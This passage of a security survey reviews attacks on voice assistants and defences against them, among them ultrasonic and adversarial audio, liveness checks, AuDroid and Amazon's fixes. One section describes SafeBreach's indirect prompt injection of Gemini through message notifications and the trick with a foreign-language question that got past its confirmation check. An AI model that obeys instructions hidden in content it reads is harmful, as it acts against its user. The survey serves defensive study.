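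EarArray, by Zhang and colleagues, measures this difference. The team could not access each microphone separately on commercial devices, so they built a cylinder with five microphones and a phone-sized block with three. In tests with synthetic speech, the voices of 25 volunteers and three ultrasonic frequencies, the cylinder distinguished ultrasonic commands from audible ones with about 99 per cent accuracy, and the block with more than 96.8 per cent. About 98 per cent of the time, the cylinder also identified which quarter of the room the ultrasound came from, which might help an owner find a hidden transmitter.

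Real smart speakers may do less well, because the popular models that the team surveyed had all their microphones on the top surface. Phones have a better layout. Nine of the eleven phones in Zhang and colleagues' list have three or four microphones, on different sides, although Xia and colleagues dismiss microphone arrays for phones because they say most have only one microphone.

Zhang and colleagues also tested three ways of evading EarArray. Hiding the transmitter behind an object, or attacking a device close to walls that reflect sound, never reduced accuracy below 97.7 per cent. Two transmitters on opposite sides of the device evaded detection more often, because each sent sound into the other's sound shadow. When both were 60 cm from the device, EarArray detected 85.7 per cent of the attacks. An attacker would have to place both transmitters carefully, which malware using the phone's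 own speaker could not do.

*SUAD* blocks ultrasonic commands instead of detecting them. The phone continuously plays adversarial audio on an 18 kHz carrier. This audio normally stays above the range of speech, so it doesn't disturb the user's commands. But an ultrasonic attack adds its own steady carrier, and the microphone's distortion mixes the two signals. This moves the adversarial audio down into the range of speech, where it disrupts the attacker's command.

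The defence succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time against wake commands from each of three ultrasonic attacks, with the transmitter 50 cm away. Two of the attacks sent their signals through a table. The user's spoken wake commands still worked during the attacks.

The explanation for this result seems incomplete. Mixing shifts the interference by the difference between the two carriers, so in a 21 kHz attack it would end up at around 3 kHz, within the range of speech. In a 40 kHz attack it would end up at around 22 kHz, where it should not disrupt the command. Yet the paper reports slightly better protection at higher carrier frequencies.

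*SUAD* reports no test against an attacker who had prepared for the defence. The defence plays its interfering signal in a loop, so an attacker could record it and design a command to withstand it. A chained attack might not need that preparation, because the signal comes from the phone's speaker, which assistants mute or turn down when they wake. If malware had already opened the assistant, the protection might be weakened or absent when the ultrasonic command arrived.

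Playing a sound all day can also disturb people and animals, since some young people and many pets can hear 18 kHz. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier defence for emitting ultrasound constantly, citing reports of headaches and nausea in people and distress in cats and dogs. *MetaGuardian* avoids playing any sound by building an acoustic metamaterial into the device's casing to defend against ultrasonic commands, adversarial audio and lasers. However, the casing can't alert the owner to an attempted attack.

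### Did somebody alter the sound to fool a model?

If developers have examples of an attack, they can train a classifier to recognise it. *Hidden Voice Commands* reports a classifier that stopped 99.8 per cent of the paper's own garbled commands. Gong and Poellabauer object that such a classifier protects only against the attack it was trained on, and that attackers can change their settings to get past it.

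A more general approach relies on the fact that slight processing often undoes adversarial audio. WaveGuard, a defence from 2021, transcribes a recording before and after a transformation, such as filtering it or reducing its precision, and treats a large difference between the transcripts as a sign of attack. For example, if a clip sounds like "good morning" to a listener but the recogniser outputs "open the door", the output may change to "good morning" after the transformation. The transcript of a genuine "open the door" should stay the same.

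AudioPure, from 2023, cleans the sound without first judging whether it is an attack. It adds a little random noise to drown out the adversarial change, then restores the speech with a diffusion model, a generative model trained to remove noise.

WaveGuard's developers also considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Transformations that rebuild the sound from features related to human hearing worked best, because they force the attacker to make changes that people are more likely to notice. This helps only if somebody can hear the changes. VRifle's changes are ultrasonic, and once its developers had prepared for the filters, most of its attacks got past even the best ones.

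Those filters would also work poorly for comparing transcripts, because they cause so many errors in ordinary requests that harmless commands would often look like attacks. Adversarial audio designed for playback in a room would be harder to catch this way, even when people can hear it, because it already withstands echoes and noise.

These defences are harder to apply to audio language models. Some produce no transcript to compare, and their answers can vary even when the audio stays the same. AudioHijack, a 2026 attack on such models, shapes its changes to resemble reverberation, so a detector would have to distinguish them from the echo of a real room. Other attacks from the same year work without fragile changes to the audio. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, some of the attacker's instructions were ordinary speech in a foreign language or a dialect. Cleaning the recording would not remove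 them, because the model recognises the words correctly and its error is to follow them.

### Does liveness detection cover every attack?

In 2018, Gong and Poellabauer argued that liveness detection could stop every known attack except impersonation, because an electronic device produces the signal in all the others. In *Robust Detection of Machine-induced Audio Attacks in Intelligent Audio Systems*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier defences for treating replayed, synthetic, hidden, ultrasonic and adversarial audio individually, and use a microphone array to detect these attacks. A 2023 survey by Li and colleagues, a different team, found that some defences work against several kinds of attack, while others stop one and leave the device open to another.

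Void's results give the claim some support, since it detected garbled and ultrasonic commands as well as replayed speech. But the devices that produce these signals leave different traces, and a detector has to learn each one. A phone's speaker spreads power across frequencies, a studio loudspeaker hardly does, and an ultrasonic transmitter's signal leaves by-products when the microphone distorts it.

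With one exception, the published tests also leave out the arrangement that matters most for phone malware, where the speaker and microphone are in the same device. Ahmed and colleagues recorded their replays on separate devices at least 15 cm from the speaker, and EarArray's transmitters were at least 20 cm away. Of the detectors covered here, only NUIT's was tested on self-issued commands, using 100 recordings from one phone.

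VRifle exposes a more basic problem, because a live person really does speak and the attacker changes how the recogniser interprets the speech. Gong and Poellabauer suggest checking only the wake word, which is always the same and so easier to analyse. In a VRifle attack, the user says the wake word and passes this check, and the attacker then replaces the rest of the request.

Checking the whole command would help, but it is unclear how much. Void detected 98.2 per cent of replays with people chatting nearby, but the command came entirely from a loudspeaker and the live voices were in the background. In VRifle, the live voice is the user's request. A defence would need to establish that nothing else contributed to the words, which is harder than establishing that a person spoke.

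VAuth comes closer to doing this, because it compares the microphone recording with the wearer's vibrations throughout the command. Feng and colleagues reduced recorded commands to the features a speech recogniser uses, then rebuilt the sound from those features. Although some rebuilt commands sounded very close to the originals, 99 per cent failed to match the vibrations from the same words. This suggests that VAuth would reject a substitute for the user's voice. VRifle, however, adds a signal to the user's voice, and VAuth keeps any part of the recording that still resembles the vibrations closely enough. A signal strong enough to change the words might destroy that resemblance, but Feng and colleagues did not test such a mixture.

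Liveness detection can also reject sound the user wants the assistant to accept, such as a disabled person's synthetic voice. If a user asks an audio language model to summarise a recorded meeting, the check would have to apply to the request and not the recording.

Direct injection is the clearest exception to the 2018 claim, because no loudspeaker distorts the recording and no room adds an echo. If the malware used speech that the same phone had recorded earlier, as RocketGo did with the phone owner's wake phrase, the recording would contain a live voice, the acoustics of a real room and the characteristics of the right microphone. Void would have no loudspeaker to detect, and NUIT's detector would find no near-ultrasound. Some voice login systems reject a recording that is too similar to an earlier one, but Gong and Poellabauer point out that a malicious command need not resemble anything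 the assistant has heard before.

A second sensor might still expose the injection. If the wearer of a VAuth necklace was silent when the command arrived, there would be no vibrations to match it. But in Feng and colleagues' prototype, software on the phone collected both signals and sent them to a server for comparison, so malware with enough control to replace the microphone's data might be able to replace the sensor's data too.

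## Defences in the operating system and at the point of action

A recording of a command doesn't show which app was playing audio at the time, what it was playing, or what opened the assistant. The device's operating system can find out all three, because it controls the speaker and microphone and, on a phone, delivers intents between apps. A defence can use this information to reject a command without judging whether it sounds genuine.

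### AuDroid: controlling where sound may go

*AuDroid* (Petracca, Sun and colleagues, 2016) modified Android to control the flow of sound on a phone. Android previously had no rule about the information that passes between apps when one plays a sound while another is recording.

AuDroid covers three audio routes: from the phone's speaker to its microphone, from its speaker to a nearby person or device, and from a nearby person or device to its microphone. An attacker could use each route to give commands or to eavesdrop, which makes six kinds of attack.

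AuDroid labels everyone and everything on these routes for integrity (whether others can trust what it produces) and secrecy (whether it may receive confidential information). It rates apps that come with the phone high on both and downloaded apps low on both. It does not allow sound to pass from a low-integrity source to a high-integrity receiver, or from a high-secrecy source to a low-secrecy receiver. The first rule stops VoicEmployer, the downloaded app in GVS-Attack, from playing sound to a built-in assistant. The second prevents a downloaded app from recording a password that the phone's screen reader speaks aloud.

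AuDroid assumes that a nearby device might obey any sound the phone plays, so it stops downloaded apps from giving orders to a smart speaker. It treats sounds from outside the phone as untrusted until the owner has authenticated, which in the prototype meant unlocking the screen.

The checks run in Media Server, the only Android process that the phone's security policy allows to access the audio hardware. Every app has to go through it, so malware can't avoid the checks by requesting sound in a different way. The modification took about 770 lines of code.

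Strict enforcement of the two rules would have interfered with 12 of the 17 popular apps in the evaluation. A locked phone could not have rung for an incoming call, and Spotify could not have played music. Petracca and colleagues therefore allowed apps to play approved audio, such as ringtones and music tracks, and allowed a downloaded app to record if the owner agrees. With these exceptions, all 17 apps ran and AuDroid still blocked all six attacks. A simpler rule that barred two apps from using the speaker and microphone at the same time would have stopped only two of the six.

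The added delay was negligible. On a Nexus 5 phone, a request to use the speaker took 24 microseconds instead of 20. A request for the microphone took 30 microseconds instead of 25, or 38 if the phone also displayed a warning that an app was recording.

The exceptions for approved audio are the weak point. Petracca and colleagues say that this audio must contain nothing malicious, but they don't explain how a phone would check this for a song that an app streams from the internet. Devil's Whisper hid commands in such songs. A phone could withdraw the exception whenever the assistant is listening, but a NUIT command finishes before the assistant has muted the speaker, so the rule would also have to cover audio played in the previous second or so.

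AuDroid also offers little protection against a transmitter elsewhere in the room once the owner has unlocked the phone, because it then treats sounds from outside the phone as trusted. Its design assumes that the operating system has not been compromised, so malware that has replaced the audio drivers, as direct injection requires, could bypass it.

### What phone makers have since restricted

Google and Apple have since added narrower controls, mostly on recording. Android 9, released in 2018, blocked background apps from using the microphone and motion sensors, although an app can keep recording if it shows a notification. Android 10 stopped most background apps from opening another app's screen. Android 12 and Apple's iOS 14 show a coloured indicator while an app uses the microphone. Both companies also let owners turn off the assistant on a locked phone.

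These rules would obstruct several steps of the older attacks.

| Rule | Step that it obstructs |
|---|---|
| No sensors for background apps | Checking whether the owner is asleep (VoicEmployer) |
| No microphone for background apps | Recording the owner's calls and measuring background noise (RocketGo) |
| No opening of other apps from the background | Waking the assistant with an intent (VoicEmployer) |
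| Microphone indicator | Recording unnoticed (RocketGo) |
| Assistant off on the lock screen | Placing calls from a locked phone (VoicEmployer) |

None of these defences controls what an app plays through the speaker. An app that already has a recording of the owner's wake phrase can play it without using an intent or the microphone, and the voice check on the phrase may accept the recording. RocketGo, a game controlled by blowing into the phone, could also still use the microphone while somebody was playing it. The microphone indicator would light up, but the player would expect it to.

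An indicator also works only if somebody looks at it. Petracca and colleagues cite a study in which people noticed visual warnings 64 to 77 per cent of the time. The figure is likely to be much lower if the attacker waits until the owner is asleep.

### Recognising the device's own playback

A device that knows what it is playing can try to remove that sound from what it hears. Smart speakers need to do this anyway, so that they can hear a request over their own music. The signal at the microphone is roughly

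y(t) = (h ∗ p)(t) + u(t) + n(t)

where p is the playback, u is the user's voice and n is background noise. The symbol h stands for the path from speaker to microphone, and h ∗ p is the playback after the casing and the room have added their echoes. The device estimates h and subtracts its prediction of h ∗ p from the recording. If a person spoke, their voice remains. If the command was only in the playback, little should be left for the assistant to obey.

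In practice, the subtraction is imperfect because the path changes when somebody moves an object near the device, and a small loudspeaker adds distortion that the prediction leaves out. Near-ultrasound causes a more basic problem, because the audible speech in a NUIT attack first appears inside the microphone, as a product of the microphone's own distortion. That speech isn't in h ∗ p, so the subtraction can't remove it.

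A device can also check where the wake word came from. *Detecting self-generated wake expressions* (Pogue and Hilmes, 2017) describes a design filed in June 2013 and owned by Amazon. It combines the signals from several microphones to listen in different directions at once. A person's voice should arrive from one direction, or perhaps two if a wall reflects it, while the device's own speaker sends sound all around the casing. The device therefore ignores a wake word it detects in most directions.

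Amazon's *Detecting self-generated wake expressions*, a continuation of that patent, adds clues such as whether the device is playing speech, how loud the playback is and whether it contains the wake word. The device could also play the wake word to itself when first switched on, note the directions from which it detects the word, and later reject any wake word that produces the same pattern.

Amazon also checks wake words on its servers. According to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, the check catches similar-sounding words, such as "election", and mentions of "Alexa" in media such as the company's own commercials. If the check finds that nobody addressed the device, the server signals it to stop listening. The page does not mention commands that an attacker plays through the device itself.

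### Why the Echo obeyed itself, and what Amazon fixed

Amazon had therefore described a solution nearly nine years before Alexa versus Alexa, although the Echo Dot in that attack may not have used it. Esposito and colleagues trace the weakness to the Echo turning down radio and Bluetooth audio after the wake word instead of pausing it. Pausing the audio would have been a simple fix, but it would have interrupted the music for every request and every false wake.

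The Full Volume flaw, which stopped the Echo from lowering its volume, seems to have been an error in how the device tracked whether audio was playing. The researchers' command, "turn off", should have ended the Bluetooth stream but did not. They believe the Echo then treated playback as finished and so did not lower the volume.

Amazon received the team's report in January 2021 and rated the severity as medium. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later rated the severity of the self-issue flaw 9.8 out of 10. Esposito writes that between December 2021 and January 2022 Amazon blocked the radio route and the trick that kept a malicious skill open through long silences, at least in the form the team had demonstrated.

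Amazon told Threatpost in March 2022 that it had fixed the "remote self-wake issue" involving skills and long silences, and that it monitors published skills for malicious behaviour. This statement is narrower than Threatpost's conclusion that Amazon patched the self-issue vulnerability. Neither Amazon nor Esposito mentions a fix for the Bluetooth route, which produced nearly all the measured results, and Esposito still called the repairs partial in May 2023. These accounts do not establish whether a current Echo would obey a command played to it over Bluetooth.

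### Matching the playback with the recording

Esposito's own defence compares what the device played with what it recorded. The two should match if the command was part of the playback, but if a person gives a command while music is playing, the recording also contains a voice that is not in the playback.

Echoes and noise make a direct comparison of the sound waves unreliable, so Esposito converts both sounds into spectrograms, which show how their energy is spread across frequencies over time. A neural network reduces each spectrogram to 20 numbers. If the distance between the two sets of numbers exceeds a threshold, the device accepts the command as coming from outside.

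The network correctly classified an average of 97 per cent of the test samples over ten training runs. Each test used only 35 samples, all recorded in the same conditions as the training data, and Esposito then changed those conditions.

| Change | Self-issued commands caught | Genuine commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| More background noise | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Device in another room | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
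| Lower volume | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Higher volume | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Several changes at once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Synthetic voice from a separate speaker | – | 9 of 10 |

The poor results at other volumes matter because an attacker can often choose the volume. More varied training data might improve these results, but ten samples per condition are too few to estimate either error rate precisely.

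The last row shows an advantage over liveness detection, which would lock out disabled people who use a synthetic voice. Esposito argues that self-issued commands are the only kind of synthetic speech that a device should always reject, because no legitimate user needs them. Stricter settings could accept only synthetic voices that the owner has registered, or reject all synthetic voices.

Near-ultrasound would probably defeat this defence too. Very high frequencies take up little space in the spectrograms, so a NUIT command would barely show in the playback but would appear in the recording as an ordinary voice. The network would therefore receive the same pattern that a genuine user produces.

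On a small computer about as powerful as an Echo Dot, the comparison also added nearly four seconds to each reply and needed more memory than the third-generation Dot has. On a server it took between 0.25 and 0.6 seconds, but the device would have to send the company a copy of whatever it was playing. Esposito sees no new privacy risk in this, because the microphone already picks up the playback during a command. Another proposal, scanning all playback for wake words, would be more intrusive if it ran on a server, because the company would receive everything the owner listened to.

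### Confirming the action

When these checks fail, the assistant can still limit what a command does. The usual safeguard is to ask for confirmation, but a spoken question and answer give little protection against an attacker who controls the sound. VoicEmployer and Alexa versus Alexa both got past such questions by playing the answer.

A PIN is stronger because the attacker has to know it. If it has four random digits and the assistant allows three attempts, an attacker who guesses has a 3 in 10,000 chance of success. But malware can record a spoken PIN, and a malicious skill such as Mask Attack can ask the user for it.

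A confirmation helps most when it comes through a channel the attacker doesn't control, such as a fingerprint on the owner's phone. The attacker then has to compromise a second device or deceive its owner. If the malware is on that phone, a tap may not be enough, since some malware can operate the screen, but a fingerprint is harder to supply.

Smart speakers are difficult to modify, so some researchers have put the safeguard outside them. *VoiceGuard* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that detects and blocks unauthorised commands without changing the speaker's hardware or software. The system is designed to stop replayed and synthesised voices, which earlier defences could stop only by altering the speaker.

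### The Gemini notification attack

An attack on Google's Gemini shows why an assistant should limit its actions even when nothing about the audio is suspicious. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), by Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach, describes using an app such as WhatsApp or Slack to send a victim an ordinary message that contained instructions for Gemini. When the victim asked Gemini to read out their notifications, it read the message and followed the instructions. The attack, which used no malicious app or hidden audio, is an example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads on a user's behalf.

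Google had tightened Gemini's limits after SafeBreach carried out a similar attack through calendar invitations. Gemini no longer let text from a message start an unrelated tool, such as the one that controls a smart home. It also blocked instructions to act once the user said "thanks" or "yes". Yair tried such delayed instructions, and Gemini refused them every time.

He then found that the window opened if the injected text made Gemini ask whether to open it and the user said "yes". He inferred that Google's check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last question. The check therefore depended on the user understanding the question.

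Yair made Gemini ask the real question, about the window, in a language the victim did not speak, and then ask a harmless one in English. In another version, he put the real question in the text of a link, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. A driver would hear only something like "are you there?" and say yes. Gemini's records then contained the question about the window and the driver's agreement.

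The same method got past other limits. Yair made Gemini save a false name for the user in its long-term memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. Gemini opened only web addresses that Google had classified as safe, but it followed a redirect from a safe address. In Yair's demonstration, the redirect opened Zoom, joined a meeting and streamed the victim's video. For that test, he set up the phone so that SafeBreach's own address led to a server he controlled.

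SafeBreach reported the attack in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped it. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the technique against real victims.

Every defence that examines the sound would have accepted the decisive command, because a live person spoke it in the owner's voice at a natural moment in a conversation. AuDroid would not have blocked it either, since no untrusted app played any sound.

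Yair argues that filters like Google's are not enough as long as one model handles both the system's instructions and outside material, because an attacker only has to look legitimate. Taking the decision away from Gemini would be a more durable defence. Ordinary software could display the exact action and wait for the owner to approve it on screen. The assistant could also lose access to the smart home while it handles a stranger's message.

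This second measure resembles the capabilities that Hardy proposed for the confused deputy problem in 1988. A request to read notifications would authorise the assistant only to read them, whatever text they contained. This is less convenient, because an owner who hears "I'm outside, let me in" would have to make a separate request to open the door.

### One chain from the defender's side

Suppose someone installs a game on their phone, and at three in the morning it plays a near-ultrasound command telling the phone's assistant to unlock the front door. The game has no permission to use the microphone, and the owner is asleep. Researchers have tested the parts of this attack but not the whole attack. Each stage leaves a record that has an innocent explanation.

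| Stage | Record | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The app plays a sound | A game used the speaker while the screen was off | A reminder to come back and play |
| The sound is near-ultrasound | Most of its energy was above 16 kHz | Two devices connecting by sound |
| The assistant wakes | The microphone picked up speech that was not in the audible playback | The owner spoke |
| The assistant requests an unlock | The lock received a command at 3 a.m. | Somebody came home late |

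AuDroid would need only the first record and the fact that the assistant was listening. It would block the sound because it came from a downloaded app, unless the game's reminders counted as approved audio.

If they did, the phone could compare the second and third records. It has an exact digital copy of what the game played, so it can square that signal, as the microphone's distortion does, and check whether the result matches the speech in the recording. Xia and colleagues' detector makes the same comparison, but it has to find the near-ultrasound in the microphone's recording. Working from the playback would avoid that difficulty and also identify the app responsible. A match would rule out the owner as the speaker, because nobody's voice would happen to match the squared signal from a game. No published experiment has tested this version.

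A NUIT command lasts less than a second, but the phone has until it contacts the lock to finish the comparison. If the signals match, it can hold the request and ask for a fingerprint. The door then stays locked while the owner sleeps, and in the morning the owner finds a notification naming the game. If the phone also reports the game to the app store, the store can look for the same behaviour on other phones.

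For this to work, the phone must keep a few seconds of playback and recording in memory. It doesn't need to send them anywhere and can delete them after comparing them. A permanent log would be more useful to an investigator, but it would show when the owner was awake, what they listened to and when they left the house.

The privacy problem is harder if the game attacks a smart speaker made by a different company from the phone. The phone has the audio it played and the speaker has the audio it recorded, so the companies would have to exchange private data to compare the two. Requiring a fingerprint for every unlock request avoids this exchange, because the lock stays shut without a fingerprint, wherever the command came from.

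How often such a system refuses genuine commands depends on which ones it checks. Suppose a hypothetical household gives 20 commands a day, a quarter of them while the device is playing something, and the check wrongly refuses one in ten commands given during playback. Checking every command would cause about 180 false refusals a year. Checking only a once-a-day request to unlock the door would cause about nine. The near-ultrasound comparison might cause fewer, although devices that connect by sound could confuse it, and so could *SUAD*, the defence that plays an 18 kHz signal all day.

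Requiring a fingerprint also removes much of the reason for using a voice assistant. Someone carrying shopping to the door has no free hand, and someone with limited movement may not be able to touch a phone at all. Checking that the owner's phone is nearby instead would not stop this attack, because the malware plays the commands from that phone. A spoken PIN keeps the request hands-free and would stop this game, which can't record, but it would not stop malware that had already recorded the owner saying the PIN.
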